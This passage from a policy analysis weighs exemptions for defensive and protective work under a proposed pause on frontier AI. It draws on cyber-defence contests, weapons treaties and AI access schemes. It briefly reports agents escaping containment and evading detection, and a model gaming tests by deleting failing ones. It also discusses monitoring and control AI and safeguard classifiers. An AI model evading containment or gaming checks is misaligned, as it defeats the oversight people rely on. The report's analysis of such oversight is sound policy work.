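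Bengio launched the research organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its more modest immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, as The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports. In July 2026 Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) described LawZero's formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor and block other models. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing for training and testing core components. The research LawZero lists consists of papers, including one with an updated design in which a neutral estimator checks the ideas of a more creative generator. Legislators can't yet count on Scientist AI to replace the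 agents that a pause would remove.

### Rules for how people run a model

If almost any capable model can become an agent, a rule could regulate how people run the model rather than the model itself. A regulator might limit how long an agent works before a person reviews its work. Operators could easily record the running time, but the limit would be hard to set because software can do a great deal in an hour. Under a one-hour limit, an operator could also stop an agent after 59 minutes and start another with its notes, so the rule would have to treat linked runs as one.

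Limits on permissions restrict what an agent can read, change and contact. An agent that can only edit a copy of a program on an isolated network should do little damage, however long it runs, if the isolation holds. But during 2026, agents in security tests attacked real outside targets, and Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent agents that escaped containment and tried to avoid detection.

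A regulator could also require a person to approve each action. Aguirre worries that people supervising a fast system that is nearly always right will end up clicking "yes, go ahead" without understanding what they approve. The regulator might instead require approval only for actions that have effects outside the test environment, which would give people fewer decisions and more time for each.

All these rules suit a pause on release or use better than a halt to training, because a model has no permissions or supervisor until somebody runs it. Like other restrictions on use, they would not stop criminals who have already downloaded a model.

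### Software repair without people

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 is unusually good evidence of what agents can do for defenders. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. Organisers had planted 63 flaws in these. The rules prohibited human interaction during the contest, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours and that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

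Most of the systems searched for flaws with two methods at once and shared results between them. One was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. The other used language models to read the code, pick out suspicious passages and write inputs that might trigger a flaw. To repair a flaw, a system used a language model to write a patch, then rebuilt the program and tried the crashing input again. Most also ran the program's own tests. If a check failed, the system gave the model details of the failure and had it try again.

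Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. An often-quoted success rate of 77%, also a combined figure for all seven systems, is based on DARPA's original count of 70 planted flaws, which it later corrected. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12.

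DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this average counts several kinds of success, including a crashing input or a correct judgment about a reported flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure overstates what a single user would spend, because seven teams were working on the same flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 and submitted 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch.

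All seven systems relied on general language models from commercial developers. Zhang and colleagues report that teams spent roughly $79,000 on language models, of which about $55,000 went to Anthropic and most of the rest to OpenAI. Only one team used an open model that it had trained further for the purpose. The language models helped the systems find flaws, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests the systems triggered 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed.

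But the systems did not always need the most advanced models. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models and still came second. Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running after those of its close rivals had stopped. A pause that left existing models in use would therefore have allowed this kind of defence to continue, whereas a ban on unsupervised agents would have ended it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had used their systems to find 83 vulnerabilities in software outside the contest.

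### The cost of human approval

During the final, the teams' systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models. Having a person spend ten seconds approving each one would have taken about 5,300 hours, enough to keep 37 people working around the clock for the whole contest. At $50 an hour, this would have cost about $264,000, more than three times what the teams spent on the models. Most changes to a program take longer than ten seconds to understand, and at a minute per query the cost would have been nearly $1.6 million. Exempting queries that only read code could reduce this, but defenders would still lose much of the speed that makes an agent worth using.

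Approving only the finished patches would cost far less. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents the planted flaws and reviewed the 110 patches that passed every automatic check. The review took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes per patch. At the same wage, each patch would cost about $36 to review, roughly 1% of what Team Atlanta spent for each correct patch. Reviewing unfamiliar software would probably take longer, since these reviewers already knew where the flaws were.

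Such a review would be worth paying for even without a pause. The reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches hid a crash without fixing its cause, and others introduced new bugs.

An hour's wait for approval probably does little harm if nobody else knows about a flaw, but it may be too long if the flaw is public, as Mythos's attack on Windows showed. A sensible rule might let an agent search for flaws and write patches freely on an isolated network, require a person to approve each patch before installation, and allow temporary emergency measures such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine.

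This would make agents safer for the defenders who use them, but it would not keep the same ability from attackers. All the finalists agreed to publish their systems, so anyone can run one without having an engineer approve the results.

### Autonomy and the four test systems

The cancer-scan reader clearly does not act on its own, because it marks an image and leaves the decision to a doctor. Aguirre lists image classifiers among the systems without strong autonomy. If the reader performed as well as an expert, it would fall into RT-1, and its maker could train it without asking for permission. A reader adapted from a general model could lose the safe harbour for passive systems if someone could easily turn it into an agent.

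The exemption's worst error is that it also covers biological design models. Such a model proposes a sequence and a person decides whether to make it, so it counts as a tool even when the sequence is for a toxin. Aguirre recognises this problem in a footnote, where he says that an expert AI system for virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He is right to make that exception, but it is based on the model's subject, not its autonomy.

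The autonomous vulnerability finder acts on its own by definition, so a simple ban on agents would exclude it, which would be too strict. Under Aguirre's plan, it might fall in RT-2 if officials examine the whole finder, because it does only one job, and its developer could then deploy it after audits. If they examine the model inside it, which is general, it could fall in RT-3. Limiting the finder's permissions and requiring human approval of finished patches would preserve most of its value to defenders.

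The general frontier model for vetted defenders qualifies only as long as it is used just for advice. Its developer could run it on company servers, watch for automated loops and cut off customers who exceeded their permissions. But security teams want such a model largely to use it as an agent. If they did, it would have all three of Aguirre's properties and would need the approvals for RT-3. If its training had passed 10^27 FLOP, he would prohibit it altogether.

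## Exempting work by field or defensive purpose

A laboratory that designs vaccines and a group that designs toxins could use AI systems with the same training compute, breadth and autonomy, so some proposals exempt kinds of work rather than kinds of system. They may exempt a field, such as medicine, weather forecasting or software security, or a purpose, usually defence or safety. Drafters and others often don't separate the two. The MIRI draft, for example, exempts both medical technology, which is a field, and safety evaluations, which are defined by their purpose.

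### Why a field is easier to check than a purpose

An inspector can tell what field a system works in from its training data and outputs, without asking what anyone intends to do with it. A weather model trains on measurements of temperature, pressure and wind, and it produces forecasts. The inspector can confirm this by opening the data set and running the model a few times. A developer can still cheat, for instance by training a general model on medical text, but the inspector can examine the data and outputs for evidence of it.

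A purpose depends on the user's intention. An engineer and an attacker looking for the same software flaw can send a model identical requests and differ only in what they do with the answer. An official would have to infer the purpose from other facts, such as who owned the computers, whether the user told the maintainer about the flaw, and whether a patch followed. Courts infer intent in a similar way in places where carrying lockpicks is a crime only if the carrier means to break in.

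A field exemption covers all work in the field, including work on attacks. The risk of exempting a field depends on its most dangerous work rather than its typical work. Weather forecasts can help an army plan an invasion, but hardly anyone would restrict forecasting for that reason. Medicine and software security are harder to exempt as a whole, because medicine includes the study of dangerous viruses and security research requires studying attacks.

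Drafters can reduce this error by naming smaller fields. An exemption for "medical imaging", for example, leaves out virology. But somebody then has to keep the list of fields up to date, and a useful defence may come from a field that nobody thought to list. An exemption for defensive work avoids that problem because it covers defences that don't exist yet, but it also covers attackers who can convincingly present their work as defensive.

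### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei made the most prominent recent proposal to treat AI work differently according to its purpose. In November 2026, he suggested a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve its successors. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

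The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without people, but may soon be able to. The testing organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

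Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh reports that its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The wait would make little sense without this exception, because Amodei wants to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing its risks can catch up, and some of that work, such as testing the newest model, requires running it. Anthropic's own models also did much of the searching when the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

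The proposed law defines the forbidden work by its effect, while Anthropic's commitment defines it by its purpose. The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes both in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Under the law, a new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic promises not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

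A test of purpose and a test of effect can lead to different results. A safety team might use the new model to work out why an older one cheats on programming tasks by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. The team's remedy might also make the next model a better programmer. Anthropic's promise would allow this work because the team was trying to stop the cheating, but the proposed law might forbid it unless an exception applied. A test of effect addresses Amodei's worry more directly, but nobody can apply it with confidence before the research is done. A test of purpose is easy to follow in good faith but also easy to evade.

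Because the waiting period restricts only AI research, it would affect few defenders outside the AI companies. The difficult exemptions therefore arise only in a few laboratories, where inspectors could plausibly check them. Anthropic already gives evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

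#### How much time the wait would gain

Estimates of the delay are modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland used the group's modelling for earlier milestones, and estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks.

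Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But the reason for the short delays doesn't depend much on these details. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, a company using the old model does the research people alone would do in 120 days, compared with 144 days' worth if it had the new model. Once the wait ends, the company can use the new model to make up the missing 24 days' worth in 10 days, so the 60-day wait delays its research by only 10 days. The delay is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement,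 and it recurs with each new model.

Häggström counts generations of models, and his estimate of the delay under Anthropic's version is more than twice as long as Gould and Bostock's. If six more generations separate the start of self-improvement from the point of no return, and no progress occurs during the waits, the six 14-day waits add up to a delay of 84 days. He chose assumptions favourable to Amodei and still considers the result hopelessly inadequate, since he wants companies to stop.

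An exception for safety work would shorten the delay further if some of that work also improved later models. In the example above, suppose a quarter of the company's research used the new model under the exception and advanced capabilities as much as ordinary research does. The wait would then set the company back 7.5 days instead of 10. Losing 2.5 days of delay is tolerable, but the whole delay would disappear if the company could describe all its research as safety work.

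### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some of the most commercially valuable AI research began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. They wanted a way to teach a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Companies later used the same method to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. An exemption for safety research would have covered the 2017 work, and an official at the time probably could not have known what it would lead to.

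Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has had similar side effects. Its researchers identified small circuits that let language models copy and continue patterns. Other researchers based simple tasks on this finding to compare new network designs, and used them to develop Hyena, a predecessor of the network behind Evo 2.

A safety test can also be used to train a model. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers build a practice network and write software that checks whether the model got in. A developer can use the same network and software to reward a model for successful break-ins, which will make it better at them. A rule could allow the test and forbid the training, but developers could still train on the practice network once the waiting period ended.

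Other safety and security work has much less effect on later models. Repairing a company's own servers mainly makes the servers safer. If a new model reads other agents' activity logs and reports misconduct, its warnings contribute little to the next model unless the company trains on them. An exception could therefore list permitted tasks, such as testing the new model, monitoring other models and repairing internal systems, and leave out research on how to train models. This would remove most of the loophole. But research on training might also teach a company how to make the next model trustworthy, so the narrow list would slow some of the work the wait is meant to allow time for.

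*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published a few weeks before Amodei's proposal, makes the same kind of narrow exception. It would forbid developers to use a new model internally for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. It would begin when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact parameters, so that the developer couldn't quietly substitute a different model. Developers could keep training the model while they waited.

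In an emergency, the auditor could let a developer use one named version of a model early to respond to a specific incident, such as damage that another model was already causing. A public body would later confirm or revoke the permission. This is about as precise as a purpose exemption can be, because it is limited to one model version and one incident, and the developer who benefits does not decide whether to grant it.

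#### Publication as a substitute for judging purpose

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also separates the field of the work from its purpose. It argues that auditors with good access could probably learn to recognise when a model is assisting with AI research, but would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capability research, because most projects involve both and the company knows more about its work than the auditor does.

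To avoid judging purpose, the group therefore suggests requiring each company to use a minimum share of its computing power for safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

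Publication has drawbacks, some of which the group acknowledges. Companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and would then learn less about their best models. Published work that raised capability would be available to everyone, including developers in countries without the rule. The arrangement also suits security research badly, because a company that finds flaws in its own systems should fix them before publishing them.

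Another option from AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but the group would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have exempted protective work from bans before. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is the closest precedent for an exemption based purely on purpose. It bans countries from developing or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty doesn't list forbidden germs, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

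The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since the late 1980s members have been expected to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but no international body verifies the declarations.

The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of medicines and did make some. Behind this cover, its scientists developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. The government also had a real programme to defend the population against biological attack, which helped conceal the offensive one. The whole effort employed tens of thousands of people.

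Other countries had warnings but no proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the treaty opened for signature.

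Inspectors would have made such a deception harder, but they would not always have been able to tell defensive work from offensive work. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that could produce germs, and had planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The US government said the work was defensive, meant to find out what an enemy could do. That may well have been true, but a country starting a weapons programme might have done much the same things.

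A pause on AI would be easier to verify than the convention in some ways. Frontier training needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. The MIRI draft would also put inspectors on site from the start. AI is harder to control in other ways. Soviet officials could hand over or destroy a stock of anthrax, but nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy of a model.

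### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also permits work for protective purposes, but it adds limits that an inspector can measure. The strictest apply to a list of chemicals that includes nerve agents such as sarin. A country may use these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Most production must take place in a single small plant, with a limit on the size of its equipment.

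The treaty allows some work elsewhere:

| Place and purpose | Limit on production of listed chemicals | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Main small plant, any permitted purpose | Within the national limit of one tonne | Declaration and inspection |
| One other site, for protective purposes | 10 kilograms a year | Declaration and inspection |
| Other sites, for research or medicine | 10 kilograms a year at each site | Declaration and inspection |
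| Ordinary laboratories, for research or medicine | Under 100 grams a year at each laboratory | None under the treaty |

The last row does not apply to protective work. A university laboratory may make a few grams of a listed chemical for cancer research without declaring it, but a laboratory that makes the same amount to test gas masks does not have this exemption. The drafters evidently thought that work described as protective needed closer monitoring than medical research.

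An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the inspections. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But its inspectors mostly visit sites that governments have declared. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any other site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

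Undeclared weapons therefore remained a problem. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Attackers used a nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, less than a year after the organisation confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A one-tonne limit does not prevent assassinations, because they take so little poison.

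The quantity limits work as well as they do because protection needs far less of a chemical than war does. A few kilograms of nerve agent are enough to test a great many gas masks, but an army would need many tonnes. AI has no similar gap. In computer security, defenders may even need more computing power than attackers, because they have to search all of their software for flaws and an attacker needs only one flaw that works. A cap on the computing power that each user could use for searching would probably hurt defenders more.

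### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception if the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

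This pause was temporary, applied only to the most dangerous work, and had an exemption for protective work, as many people now want for a pause on AI. The New York Times reported that the pause initially stopped 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health released 10 of them over the next three years, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The MERS projects show why the pause was too strict without the exception. The MERS virus doesn't infect ordinary mice well, so researchers who want to test a vaccine in mice may first adapt the virus to them. The adapted virus is more harmful in a mammal, so the wording of the pause covered it, even though the mice were only stand-ins for human patients.

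The definition could also be too loose, because it depended on a forecast. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health decided that the pause did not cover experiments with modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because it did not expect the modified viruses to be more dangerous. In 2021 the agency disclosed that mice infected with one of them had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus. It called the result unexpected and said the project's viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have become it. AI research is at least as unpredictable, so a rule against work "expected" to raise capability would lead to similar misjudgments.

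In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. The new policy exempted surveillance and vaccine production, even when they involved modifying a virus.

Officials could manage these exceptions because the government was already funding the research. There were only 21 projects, each had a written proposal with a stated aim, and an agency could enforce its decision by withholding money. The government could only ask privately funded researchers to pause. AI companies fund most frontier research themselves and run many experiments without writing a proposal for each. They also work to shorter schedules. If an official took two months to approve an exception to Amodei's 60-day wait, the approval would arrive as the wait ended.

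### Export controls on intrusion software

The closest precedent to the vulnerability finder is the set of rules on "intrusion software" added in 2013 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls. The group defined this as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract data or make the computer run outside instructions. It wanted to restrict companies that were selling spyware to repressive governments. The rules covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

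Each member applies the controls through its own laws, usually by requiring exporters to get a licence. The arrangement has no inspectors. When the US government published a draft rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a software flaw to a foreign software maker, because a good report often explains how to exploit the flaw. Google said that it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its security staff worked in several countries. Because of the legal uncertainty, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan where researchers were to reveal new flaws so that companies could fix them.

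The US government withdrew its draft and asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The definitions refer to communication with the people responsible for repairing a flaw or dealing with an attack, and don't rely on a claim of good intentions. Somebody can check, for example, whether a researcher sent a report to the company that maintains the software.

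The American rule that finally took effect in 2022 also depends on conduct. It allows many exports of security tools without a licence, but not if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on computers without the owner's permission.

The controls had less success against spyware. Israel isn't a member but bases its own controls on the group's lists. Its defence ministry licensed the company NSO Group to export the spyware Pegasus. NSO said it sold Pegasus to governments for fighting crime and terrorism, but some customers used it against journalists and politicians. Licensing officials had accepted a stated purpose they could not enforce after the sale.

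The 2017 exemption suits the output of an AI vulnerability finder better than the finder itself, because it permits people to share what they know about particular flaws. A finder can search for new flaws in any program its user chooses, so its developer can't show that it is defensive by pointing to one responsible report. Export controls also apply only when something crosses a border, while a pause would have to cover how people use an AI system within a country.

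A pause could still define a defensive purpose by conduct. It could permit an AI that finds software flaws to search a program if the owner had agreed, or if the program was open-source and the AI worked on an isolated copy. The user would have to report each flaw to the maintainer within a set time and keep logs for an inspector. An attacker could agree to these conditions but would have to break them to attack anyone, and an inspector could at least notice missing reports.

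### Verdicts on the four test systems

The cancer-scan reader would easily qualify for an exemption based on either field or purpose. An inspector can see from its images and markings that it belongs to medical imaging, and dangerous uses are too unlikely for the user's intentions to matter. A field exemption would also protect a scan reader built on a general model, provided that the exemption covered the finished product and users could submit only scans.

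Biological design models need stricter treatment. An exemption for all of medicine or biology would be too loose because it would include the design of toxins. An exemption for protective purposes sets the right limit, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that such wording achieves little if nobody inspects the work. Inspectors would have trouble assessing a design that exists only as a file, so they would do better to check what the laboratory orders and produces as well as what it asks the model.

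For the autonomous vulnerability finder, an exemption based on purpose works better than one based on compute, breadth or autonomy, as long as the rule counts work as defensive only when the owner consents and the flaws are reported to maintainers. An exemption for the whole field of software security would also cover attackers. The consent and reporting requirements can't stop people from secretly running a published finder, but they would make that use illegal while keeping defenders' use legal.

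A general frontier model for vetted defenders does not belong to any single field. A defensive reason for training it should not exempt the training run, because the finished model could be used for attack as well as defense. Under Amodei's waiting period, the developer could offer the model to defenders immediately and would have to wait only before using it to build a successor. Any exemption for the model's use would depend on what the defenders did with it, and the developer would have to know who they were.

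## Exempting approved users and institutions

An access rule leaves an AI model as it is and limits who may build or use it. Many countries treat morphine this way. Manufacturers don't have to weaken the drug, but only licensed people may prescribe it, and hospitals have to account for what they use. A pause could likewise halt the general release of frontier models but exempt approved hospitals, power companies and security teams.

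Such an exemption needs rules on who may apply and a check that applicants are who they say they are. It also needs limits on use, and logs that let the developer see whether users respect those limits. The developer must be able to withdraw access, which depends on the other parts because the developer may never learn of a violation without logs, and an expelled user can return under another name if nobody checks identities.

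All of this requires the developer to keep the model's weights (its learned parameters) on machines it controls or can monitor. Once a user has downloaded the weights, nobody can log what that user does with them or cut off access.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Much of this blocking is done by classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic relaxes them for approved users, so it doesn't have to train a second model for defenders.

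The blocks also stop legitimate work. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes how a classifier interrupted Anthropic's Opus 5.5 mid-session and a weaker model took over. He applied for approval, went through an identity check and got access. He notes that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.

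### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first tried a restricted release in April 2026 with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic said in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It wanted the organisations behind the most important software to fix its flaws before attackers had a similar model.

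Project Glasswing had about 50 partners at first, and Anthropic added about 150 in June, from more than 15 countries. Anthropic selected organisations mainly on the basis that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

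In roughly the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. By the end of July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based that number on a survey of only some partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

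Repairs went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain this software, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record of its open-source work listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes in the previous two months.

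These figures probably understate the repair rate. Most of the findings were unverified, and VulnCheck, a security company, had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the record. If maintainers had fixed all 442, that would be about 8% of the 5,500 open-source flaws that Anthropic had verified by October. Even 8% is low, and in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

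Companies that repair their own code did better, even with a weaker model. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was available to everyone. An eligibility test should therefore consider whether applicants can repair what they find, as well as how important their software is. Open-source maintainers may need money and staff more than they need a stronger model. Anthropic has since offered them free scans, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. But more scans mean more reports to check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.

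### Three tiers of approval

In October 2026 Anthropic opened its most capable models to many more security teams through its Cyber Verification Program. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
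| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of competence, such as a testing accreditation. A small testing firm without accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

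Approved users still face limits. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, and a security firm needs separate approval before it uses the model for clients. Anthropic normally stores users' data to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The tiers differ greatly in how much they allow. Anthropic tested the safeguards on Opus 5.5 with 50 cyberattack tasks. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards, The Hacker News reports. Protection against misuse at that tier depends almost entirely on choosing trustworthy users and monitoring them.

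OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It recommends its general model GPT-5.5, with this access, for most defensive work. It made a more permissive variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group of approved partners. That group faces stricter verification and controls on each account, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*.

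The companies treat unlogged use differently. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may restrict its most capable security models where it can't see how customers use them, for example when it stores no data. Anthropic requires data storage by default, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models internally without data storage. Some customers have good reasons to keep their data private, such as a bank testing its own payment system. But a law that exempted approved users would still need someone, perhaps the customer, to keep logs that an inspector is entitled to read.

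### The pause on general release

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This pause is separate from the six-week delay in pre-training. According to CyberScoop, Amodei said he might extend that delay if the company's progress on safety and security by January was unsatisfactory.

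Approved defenders keep their access to existing models during the pause. The Cyber Verification Program includes Mythos 5.2, the newest version, and accepts new applicants. Approved users may also get later models before the public does. Anthropic said in October that every tier would include "new models moving forward", and a pause on general release doesn't rule that out. Defenders would then have time to use a new model to find flaws before most attackers could use it.

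The delay in training affects everyone, however, because Anthropic can't give defenders a model that it hasn't trained. A law that stopped only general release would hinder defenders much less than one that stopped training, but it would let companies keep building stronger models and using them internally. People who mainly fear misuse could accept that, but those who fear losing control of a model would think most of the danger remained.

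### A single laboratory above the cap

An access rule can also apply to building models. *Taking control*, a 2023 policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above the global compute cap. Miotti's draft treaty for that cap includes no such exemption.

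*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that the laboratory's researchers start with models about as capable as the largest existing ones and redesign them so that people can understand and limit what they do. The researchers would build more capable models only after proving that the current ones were safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. The first products would probably be scientific results from narrow systems, such as new medicines. MAGIC would check the results for danger before sharing them with member countries, so a hospital could benefit without using the models itself.

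Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide staff into separate groups and investigate their backgrounds and private lives. Employees who leaked secrets could go to prison, and those who left could not work on similar projects.

The main argument for the exemption is that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them. A company that stops to study a worrying result risks losing customers to a rival, but MAGIC would have no rivals and could take as long as it needed. Member governments would oversee MAGIC. They would also share its benefits, which gives countries without a frontier laboratory a reason to support the cap.

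Critics object that an uncontrollable system is just as dangerous in an approved laboratory. The cap exists because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and a laboratory's staff wouldn't learn how from being approved by a treaty. Guards and isolated computers can keep thieves out, but a system is only useful if people read and use its output, which could mislead them. Yudkowsky's call for a halt without exceptions for governments or militaries reflects the same worry.

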